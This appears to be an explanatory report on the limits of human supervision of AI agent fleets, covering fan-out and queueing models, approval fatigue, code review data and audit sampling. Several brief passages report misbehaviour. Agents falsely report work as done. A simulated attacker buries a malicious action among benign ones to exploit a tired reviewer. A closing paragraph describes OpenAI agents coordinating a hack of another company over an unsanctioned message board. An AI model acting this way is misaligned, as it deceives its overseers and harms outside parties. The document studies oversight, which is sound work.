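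$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{U+A}{A}.$$

Suppose a coding agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of a person's help. Each agent takes up 4 minutes in every 24, so six agents fill the person's time and the fan-out is 6.

The unattended time ends when the agent's work stops being good enough, which may be well before the agent asks for help. If the agent misreads the task after 8 minutes and spends the next 12 building on the mistake, $U$ is 8 and the fan-out is only 3. An operator who measures $U$ as the time between an agent's questions will therefore overestimate how many agents one person can handle.

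Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), compare two extremes. A car needs its driver's attention almost all the time, so nobody can drive two at once. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for months, so one person can look after many. Their experiments used simulated robots that searched for targets. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), users gained little from more than about eight robots, though the limit depends heavily on the task and some tasks don't seem to have one.

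### When several agents need help at once

One person could supervise six agents only if their requests for help were evenly spaced. In practice, three may need help in the same minute, and then none for the next 15 minutes.

Queueing theory has a standard model for this, which engineers often explain with a mechanic who looks after several machines. Suppose the unattended and attention times vary randomly around 20 and 4 minutes (with exponential distributions), and the person helps one agent at a time. With $N$ agents, the chance that exactly $n$ of them are stopped, either waiting for help or getting it, is proportional to

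$$\frac{N!}{(N-n)!}\left(\frac{A}{U}\right)^{n}.$$

The averages follow from these chances:

| Agents | Person busy, % | Agents running | Average wait for help, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 60 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 81 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 93 | 4.6 | 10.4 |
| 12 | over 99 | 5.0 | 24.2 |

One person can keep at most five agents running, because they can restart one every 4 minutes and each then runs for 20 minutes. Going from six agents to twelve adds less than one running agent. With twelve, about five run while seven are stopped, six of them waiting in the queue.

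People also can't work well when they are busy 93% or 99% of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In this example, supervising four agents keeps the person below that level, and adding a fifth takes them to 72%.

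Cummings and Mitchell ran simulated missions in which one person supervised four unmanned aircraft. They added a waiting time $W$ to the formula, which covers both the queue and the time before the operator notices that an aircraft needs help:

$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{U}{A+W}+1.$$

If the agents in the example wait 4 minutes on average, the fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5. Cummings and Mitchell found that including waits lowered estimates of an operator's capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators had failed to notice that an aircraft was in trouble. The estimate fell by 36% even for a highly automated system that needed the operator only for exceptions.

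Waiting is less dangerous for a coding agent than for an aircraft. A stopped agent usually loses only time, unless it holds a file that others need. But an agent that carries on after a mistake never enters the queue for the supervisor's attention, so it gets no help until someone notices the mistake. For language models too, that delay is probably a more serious limit than the wait in the queue.

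### Longer runs and shorter interruptions

Doubling the unattended time from 20 to 40 minutes raises the fan-out from 6 to 11, and so does halving the attention time from 4 minutes to 2. But if an agent that works twice as long produces twice as much to review, the attention time rises to 8 minutes and the fan-out stays at 6. A more capable model helps only if its work becomes quicker to check, or if people check less of it.

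Better instructions have a similar drawback, because writing them takes time. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that can work alone for a long time once its user has written the goal in formal logic, but writing the logic takes so long that the user would be better off with a simpler robot. Half an hour spent writing instructions for an agent likewise counts as operator attention, though it may still be worthwhile if many agents can use the same instructions.

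Users also cut unattended time short when they don't trust the machine. Olsen and Wood first tried to measure how long a robot could run before it got stuck, but this overestimated how long people left it alone, because users saw dead ends coming and stepped in early. Users also gave the robots easier, shorter goals because they doubted that the robots could solve small problems by themselves.

Attention time tends to grow with the number of agents. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: choosing which robot to help, remembering what it was doing, working out a solution and giving the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots to look through, and remembering takes longer when their situations are more varied. If these delays add one minute to each 4-minute stop, the fan-out in the example drops from 6 to 5.

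An agent can save time by asking a question before it is stuck, because it can work on other parts of the task while it waits. But *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a mathematical model of agents that share one person's attention, points out that every question delays the other agents. If an agent asks something it could have looked up, another may have to wait for an answer that only the person can give. In the model, giving agents more work to do while they wait can make them ask sooner, which increases the demand on the person. An operator may therefore want to limit questions across the whole fleet.

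### Why people stop noticing mistakes

These formulas treat every minute of attention as equally useful. Research on how people work with machines gives several reasons to doubt that.

People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Someone who watches a reliable fleet has a similar job, because nearly everything on the screen is fine.

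People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. They are more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own view. A related problem is *approval fatigue*, in which someone who has approved a long series of harmless requests stops reading new ones.

Switching between agents makes supervision harder because the person has to remember what each one was doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell note that operators lose track of a situation when they have too much to do, or so little that they get bored. So giving each supervisor fewer agents won't always make them more alert.

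*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. The paper builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to step in when something unusual happens. A programmer who hasn't written payment code for two years may struggle to find a fault in an agent's.

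The short-term effects are well established, but the evidence for lasting damage is weaker. Much of it comes from people who used AI to write or make decisions, not from people who spent months supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorize. The difference is real, but users could still adapt.

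The remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose include regular breaks, rotating people between tasks, and having reviewers write down their own decision before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors in the agents' output, which would let the operator estimate the share of errors a reviewer misses. If a reviewer approves 8 of 20 planted errors, they are probably missing about 40% of errors like those. As with the tests of model judges, the planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the reviewer may learn to recognize them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and they haven't tested the remedies together.

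Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk AI systems be able to spot anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, and that agents don't automatically count as high-risk.

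### What developers do instead of watching

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents, most of them daily. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They set limits beforehand, planned the task with the agent, and reviewed the result. Planning often meant dividing the job into small pieces that were easy to test.

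Those who did notice a mistake partway through found it hard to correct. One reported having to stop the agent, change the prompt and start again, because giving it the right information didn't get it back on track. Another described agents that began doing "random things" after half an hour or an hour. In the fan-out formula's terms, the unattended time had ended, but the screen didn't necessarily show it.

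Developers also had trouble reviewing the agent's code because they found it harder to understand than their own. They felt they had to reread all of it after every correction in case the agent had changed something else, so two rounds of corrections would mean reading it three times.

To save time, many used shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
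- They skimmed the output for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well.

One developer, who had been learning the programming language Go for less than a month, shipped a feature in it after reviewing every line and thinking the code "looked legit". Another gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although different models often make the same mistakes.

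Tests are the most defensible of these shortcuts, as long as people check the tests. Relying on the plan is riskier because agents sometimes report work they haven't done. The developers varied their effort, though. One read and approved every line of code that other systems would depend on, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues didn't test the code, so they couldn't measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. Most of the tasks were small, which made it easier to skip watching the agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite the study repeatedly as evidence that oversight is getting weaker, but Passi worked on both papers, so the papers aren't independent.

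### Can more approvals make a fleet less safe?

Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that, beyond a certain point, sending more of the agents' actions to a person for approval lets more dangerous actions through, because the reviewer gets tired and approves everything.

Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting a folder or installing a package, and had a model score how risky each one was. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes for the first $C$ reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action fell by 2 percentage points with each review until it reached 20%:

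$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\,\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr),$$

where $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far. With $C=25$, the reviewer reaches the 20% minimum at the 65th review.

| Reviews before fatigue, $C$ | Safest share of actions to review, % | Dangerous actions missed at that share, % | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 56 | 69 |
| 25 | 64 | 42 | 57 |
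| 50 | 72 | 22 | 39 |

Safety rises and then falls as a person reviews a larger share of actions. The software lets dangerous actions through if the person reviews too few, but reviewing too many is exhausting.

No people took part in the experiment, and the curve follows from the assumed fatigue formula, as Turan acknowledges. The formula also leaves out rest. A reviewer who could handle all 125 actions before tiring would catch every dangerous one by reviewing everything, and the upside-down U would disappear. An operator therefore can't use the percentages to decide how many actions to send for approval, but they are a good reason to measure how a reviewer's accuracy changes over a day.

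Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. With $C=25$ and a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. With a policy that sent only 26%, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions. This result again depends on the fatigue formula, but it illustrates why unnecessary requests can be harmful even when the person answers each one correctly.

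It is also unclear which actions the reviewer should stop. Turan had a language model label 125 actions in each of three roles. It called 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role. Human reviewers could disagree in a similar way, so an operator would need to tell them how much risk to accept.

### How often people step in

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study based on a survey and interviews with people who build agents, found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Developers often limit the number of steps deliberately, so the figure doesn't show how long the agents could have continued safely.

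OpenAI's agents work for much longer, but people had intervened in over half of their successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). That could still allow a fairly high fan-out. If an agent works unattended for six hours in total and needs an hour of help and review, one person could supervise about seven such agents. But the reported figure covers only successful tasks and doesn't include how long each intervention took.

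Permission prompts interrupt people more often and are easier to answer without thinking. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of them. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so this rate doesn't establish approval fatigue, though many people cite such numbers as evidence of it. To find out whether users were reading the prompts, Anthropic would have to know how often they approved requests they should have refused.

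### Two agents, four or a dozen

People who use coding agents every day disagree about how many they can manage. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani (2026) puts his limit at three or four. He finds it tiring to wonder whether an agent he hasn't checked for twenty minutes is going wrong. He also cites Willison's remark that running four agents leaves a person worn out by 11 a.m.

Before starting any agents, Osmani now decides how long the session will last and gives each agent a task that should fit in that time. For three agents over two hours, he allows 30 minutes to review each result. He says six half-supervised agents appear to get more done, but three give him more code he is willing to use. His limit also depends on the work, since two agents on unfamiliar design problems can be more tiring than four on routine changes.

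In *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents*, Duthu (2026) put his limit at two agents in March 2026. Eleven weeks later he was sometimes running a dozen and felt less frazzled. Duthu, an engineer at Mergify, which sells tools for merging code, credits agents that can finish more of a task alone and a screen that shows which one needs him. Before he had that screen, he spent hours looking for old sessions among forty terminal tabs.

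The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Duthu keeps a session open until the code is in use, so many of his dozen sessions are finished and waiting for someone else's review. He says that more than two rarely need his attention in the same five minutes, and that two simultaneous interruptions are as hard to handle as before.

The queueing model gives a similar result if agents run for longer. If twelve agents each work for two hours and then need 4 minutes of help, the person is busy 38% of the time, and more than two agents are stopped at once about 4% of the time. Duthu doesn't publish his times, but longer runs could explain how he went from two agents to a dozen without getting better at multitasking.

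However, the 4 minutes in that example don't include a careful review of two hours' work. Duthu reviews his agents' code, and a colleague also reviews every change. He closed about thirty small tasks in three weeks, and admits that this made reviewing harder for his colleagues and that some of the tasks may not have been worth their time. A person's fan-out can therefore rise partly because other people are doing more of the checking.

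Duthu now has other agents criticize each change before a person sees it. The team is moving towards checking only the purpose and the tests of simple changes, instead of every line. He thinks the team is faster overall, but he can't yet prove that the agents catch what a careful person would. If they don't, his dozen agents are getting less supervision than the two he had in March.

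## What does supervising a fleet cost in engineering work?

An operator pays for some supervision once, however many agents it runs, and pays for the rest again every time an agent finishes something.

| Work | What makes it take more of people's time |
|---|---|
| Writing specifications and tests | More kinds of task |
| Building the harness | Very little, since most of it comes before the first run |
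| Repairing the harness | New kinds of fault and new model versions |
| Logging and replay | Very little, though storage costs grow with the fleet |
| Reviewing output | More outputs |
| Handling flags | More outputs and more false alarms |
| Investigating incidents | More incidents and longer logs |

One specification can cover a hundred thousand contracts, but each new software feature needs its own. Superset's *Managing coding agents in parallel* describes this problem at a company that sells software for directing agents. Each person could reliably manage five to seven agents, and the company wanted to raise that to 100 by the end of 2026. But a person had to review each agent's code, give feedback and choose its next task, and most agents spent longer waiting for review than working. Even instant reviews would not have been enough, because nobody could write 100 specifications a day.

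The cost of building a harness is harder to find out, because published accounts such as Cursor's leave out the engineers' time.

A rough formula shows which costs come to dominate. Let $F$ be the hours an operator pays once, $K$ the number of different problems engineers have to fix, $c$ the hours each one takes, $N$ the number of outputs, $r$ the share that people read and $m$ the hours per reading. The total is

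$$H = F + cK + mrN .$$

Suppose the harness and tests take 400 hours, engineers fix 40 problems at 4 hours each, and reading an output takes two minutes:

| Outputs | Hours if people read everything | Hours if people read 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 593 | 562 |
| 100,000 | 3,893 | 727 |
| 1,000,000 | 33,893 | 2,227 |

Nearly all the work is building and repairing when there are a thousand outputs, but reading when there are a million, unless people read only a small share of them. A bigger fleet would also reveal some new problems, but $K$ should grow much more slowly than $N$ because many agents tend to have the same problem.

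### A company that doubled its output

A *pull request* is a set of code changes that a developer submits for others to check before it is merged into the main code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

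The company reached its goal. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they began using it, with developers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months as a control group. Their main estimate is that AI increased output 1.46-fold. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

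Reviewing changed more than writing did:

| Share of pull requests with | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89 | 68 |
| A human review with a written comment | 39 | 21 |
| An automated AI review | 19 | 84 |

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Together, these figures imply that people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, and that the number nobody reviewed rose about ninefold.

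The merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, though the share of pull requests that didn't get merged rose from 9% to 15%. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

Reviewers didn't stop the company from doubling its output, because it let software review most changes and, towards the end, approve some of them. There is some evidence that reviewers' time was scarce. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, though they may also have been more complex in ways the study couldn't measure.

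The study can't show whether the missing reviews would have caught anything. Developers revert code only after someone notices a fault, and a company that reads less of its code may notice fewer faults. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can take years to show up. He and colleagues accept that they can rule out only a sudden drop in quality. The company was also unusually keen on AI, and the study doesn't record how many agents each developer ran.

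The company's Claude Code fees also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer a month between July 2025 and April 2026. That is still only about $19 per pull request, so a careful human review probably cost more than the agent's work.

### From code to releases

An increase in merged code may not bring an equal increase in usable software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, then compared the two over the following 30 weeks. Developers using every type of tool made 180% more commits but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

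Comparing the 180% increase in commits with the 30% increase in releases is somewhat misleading, because the two figures cover different tools. The 180% is the sum of 36% from autocomplete, 109% from agents that a developer supervises as they work and 34% from agents that work alone. The 30% covers only the first two, because the study couldn't measure how agents working alone affected releases. For those two, the increases are 145% in commits and 30% in releases. That gap is still big, but it excludes the agents that most resemble a fleet.

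The supervised agents had these effects at each stage:

| Stage | Increase, % |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741 |
| Commits | 109 |
| Pull requests | 65 |
| Releases | 20 |

Demirer and colleagues didn't measure review directly, and most of the gain disappeared before colleagues would normally review the code. Developers changed 8.4 times as many lines but submitted only 1.65 times as many pull requests. Part of this gap may be because agents tend to write longer code than people do. Review could account for some of the drop from a 65% gain in pull requests to a 20% gain in releases, but so could testing or deciding which features to ship. Counting releases also leaves out any increase in how much each release contains.

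Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines what arrives from the previous stage with human effort. The *elasticity of substitution* says how easily one can replace the other. Their estimate is 0.25, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people. If the human effort at a stage stays fixed, its output can grow at most by a factor of

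$$(1-\theta)^{-1/3},$$

where $\theta$ is the percentage by which the stage's output initially rises when it receives 1% more from the stage before. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the limit is 1.26. An unlimited supply of code would then raise output by only 26%.

This limit constrains a large fleet only while the stage still needs the same human effort. The company that He and colleagues studied got past it by spending less human attention on each change. Some changes went unread, and whether that was wise depends on what they contained.

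### What people leave unread

Other projects have made the same choice. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular public repositories had no recorded review. Someone may have read a few of those without leaving a comment.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Throughout the study, people other than the code's author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. For developers classed as fleet operators, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%. In repositories that stayed active throughout, it fell to 40%, so about half the apparent drop may come from changes in which repositories the study counted.

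Projects seem to choose which changes to review. Among those that merge some work without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' pull requests went unreviewed at rates of 69% for tests, 41% for reorganized code and 25% for bug fixes. Reviewing bug fixes first makes sense, but leaving tests unreviewed is riskier than it looks, because operators use tests to decide whether to accept everything else.

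### What 3,000 checks can establish

An operator can estimate how often unread outputs are wrong by having people check an *audit sample*, a random selection of the outputs. If each output is wrong with probability $p$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ random outputs is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So if people check 3,000 random outputs and find nothing wrong, the operator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%.

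Checking 3,000 outputs at two minutes each takes 100 hours. That is enough for a batch of 100,000 or ten million, so this is the one kind of human checking that doesn't have to grow with the fleet. But an error rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 1,000 errors in a million outputs, and all of them could be in one customer's files.

Finding 15 errors in a sample of 3,000 outputs would suggest an error rate of 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.28% to 0.82%. A million outputs would then probably contain between 2,800 and 8,200 errors.

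The result applies only to the batch people sampled from, and it gives much weaker evidence about any one part of that batch. If the 3,000 outputs are spread evenly over ten customers, finding no errors in one customer's 300 shows only that that customer's error rate is below about 1%.

The people checking the sample make mistakes too. If they notice only 60% of errors, finding none in 3,000 outputs puts the limit at about 0.17%, or roughly 1,700 errors in a million. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes how to correct for this when experts have rechecked some of the reviewers' decisions. Suppose the reviewers catch a share $s$ of real errors and wrongly reject a share $f$ of good outputs. If they mark a share $q$ of the sample as wrong, the true error rate is

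$$e=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

If reviewers reject 2.6% of outputs, catch 80% of errors and wrongly reject 1% of good outputs, the true error rate is about 2%. If nobody knows how reliable the reviewers are, one review per output generally isn't enough to work out the error rate, so the operator has to get a second review for at least part of the sample.

### When a sample isn't enough

Whether checking a sample of outputs is enough depends on how much a mistake costs. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, a two-minute check costs $2. At an error rate of 0.1%, reviewers check 1,000 outputs on average to find one error, which costs $2,000. Checking every output is worth the money only if the average error does more than $2,000 of damage. A wrong subject label in an archive does far less damage than that, but a $50,000 payment to the wrong account does far more and is hard to reverse, so someone has to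 check it before the money leaves.

Checking a larger sample quickly becomes impractical when errors are very rare. To be 95% confident that a million outputs contain fewer than ten errors, reviewers would have to check about 260,000 of them and find no errors. At two minutes per output, that would take nearly 8,700 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. If a single mistake could delete a customer's only copy of their records, the operator needs a software rule that blocks the deletion or a backup that can restore the records.

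### Correcting a total from a small sample

A sample that does find errors can also be used to correct a total, through a method called *prediction-powered inference*. The model labels everything, people label a random sample, and the differences between the two show how far off the model's total is. For a share, such as the share of letters about housing, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j-f(x_j)\bigr).$$

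Here $f(x)$ is the model's label (1 for housing and 0 for anything else), $y$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of letters in the archive and $n$ is the number that people check. The first part is the model's answer, and the second is the model's average error in the sample.

In the earlier archive of 100,000 letters, the model labelled 10,800 as being about housing, but the true number was 10,000. In a random sample of 2,000, we would expect people to find about 18 letters that the model wrongly labelled as housing and 2 that it missed. The model's count for the sample would then be 16 too high, which is 0.8% of the sample. Subtracting 0.8% of 100,000, or 800, from the model's total of 10,800 gives 10,000.

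A real sample would differ somewhat from those numbers, with a 95% margin of error of about 440 letters either way. If the archive used only the 2,000 human labels, the margin would be about 1,300. To get the same precision without the model, people would have to label about 18,000 letters, which would take 600 hours instead of 67.

The saving depends on how good the model is, because it comes from the model's errors being rarer than housing letters and so varying less from sample to sample. With a bad model, the correction is less precise but still valid, provided that the sample is random and the human labels are right. That helps to explain why corrections of this kind removed false effects but missed many more real ones when Baumann and colleagues tested them.

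A historian who wants to compare decades needs a sample from each one. In the other archive example, the model missed 500 housing letters from the 1950s and none from the 1960s. Checking 1,000 letters from each decade would correct the 1950s count from 4,500 to about 5,000, give or take 310, and the false growth in interest would disappear. But anyone searching the archive for housing would still miss nearly all of the 500 letters, because their labels would still be wrong.

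### Sending people the doubtful cases

To fix individual outputs, the operator has to pick out the ones most likely to be wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much human review this takes, using 750 cases in which an agent searches a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent also states its confidence, and if that is below a threshold, the case goes to a clinician. The study set each system's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

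GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy when they worked alone, 72.8% and 72.5%. People had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases to reach a target accuracy of 76%, but only 29.6% of Sonnet's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. Sonnet needs less review because its confidence is a better guide to whether its answer is right. Given one right and one wrong answer, it is more confident in the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

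Some of that reviewing provides a safety margin. The method aims for 81% on the first half of the cases so that a system will still pass on new ones. To reach 81% with either system, reviewers picking cases at random would have had to review about 48% of them, so confidence is a useful but far from perfect guide. In the test, the two systems with their reviewers reached 82.8% and 85.6%, well above the target.

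Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would be right 90% of the time; no clinician reviewed the cases in this experiment. Under that assumption, no amount of review could raise overall accuracy above 90%. To reach 85%, every system needed people to review more than nine cases in ten. An operator who wants accuracy much above 85% would save hardly any human work with these agents, unless its reviewers are right more than 90% of the time.

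Ranking models at a single target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence scores were more informative, yet people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. When an agent gives many cases the same confidence score, there are few places to set the review threshold, and the nearest available threshold for Qwen sent far more cases to people than the target required. Operators may want to compare models at several targets on their own work before choosing one.

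Flags from a separate detector take up people's time in the same way. The detector described earlier produced 6,700 flags for every 100,000 outputs, which would take about 223 hours to read at two minutes each.

### Logs and investigations

When a run fails, someone has to find the cause, which often lies much earlier in the run. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the first error typically came 18% of the way through, and the failure appeared after another two-thirds of the run. In a run of 1,000 steps, an engineer working backwards from the failure would have to go through about 670 steps to reach the first error. A log that starts recording only when an alarm goes off would miss the cause.

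Saved states let an engineer return an agent to an earlier point and run it again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of 95 runs. In another 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or rule again, so somebody had to change it first.

Replaying an agent is also riskier than replaying an ordinary program. Payment systems usually detect a repeated request by checking that it is identical to the first, but a replayed model writes the request again and may word it differently. A restored agent can then pay the same bill twice. To prevent this, the harness has to record which outside actions have taken effect, which many agent frameworks don't do. Engineers can build this once for the whole fleet, and doing so takes much less work before the first incident than after it.

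Many agents produce more to read, including their messages to one another. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand how its agents had used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of another company.

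Models can do some of this reading. *How good are slop vestigators* reports that the best models recovered up to 51% of the findings researchers were looking for when investigating a swarm of agents, and that these models did better with more time. In a real investigation, nobody has the list of findings beforehand, so an engineer who receives a model's report can't tell which findings are missing without going back to the logs.
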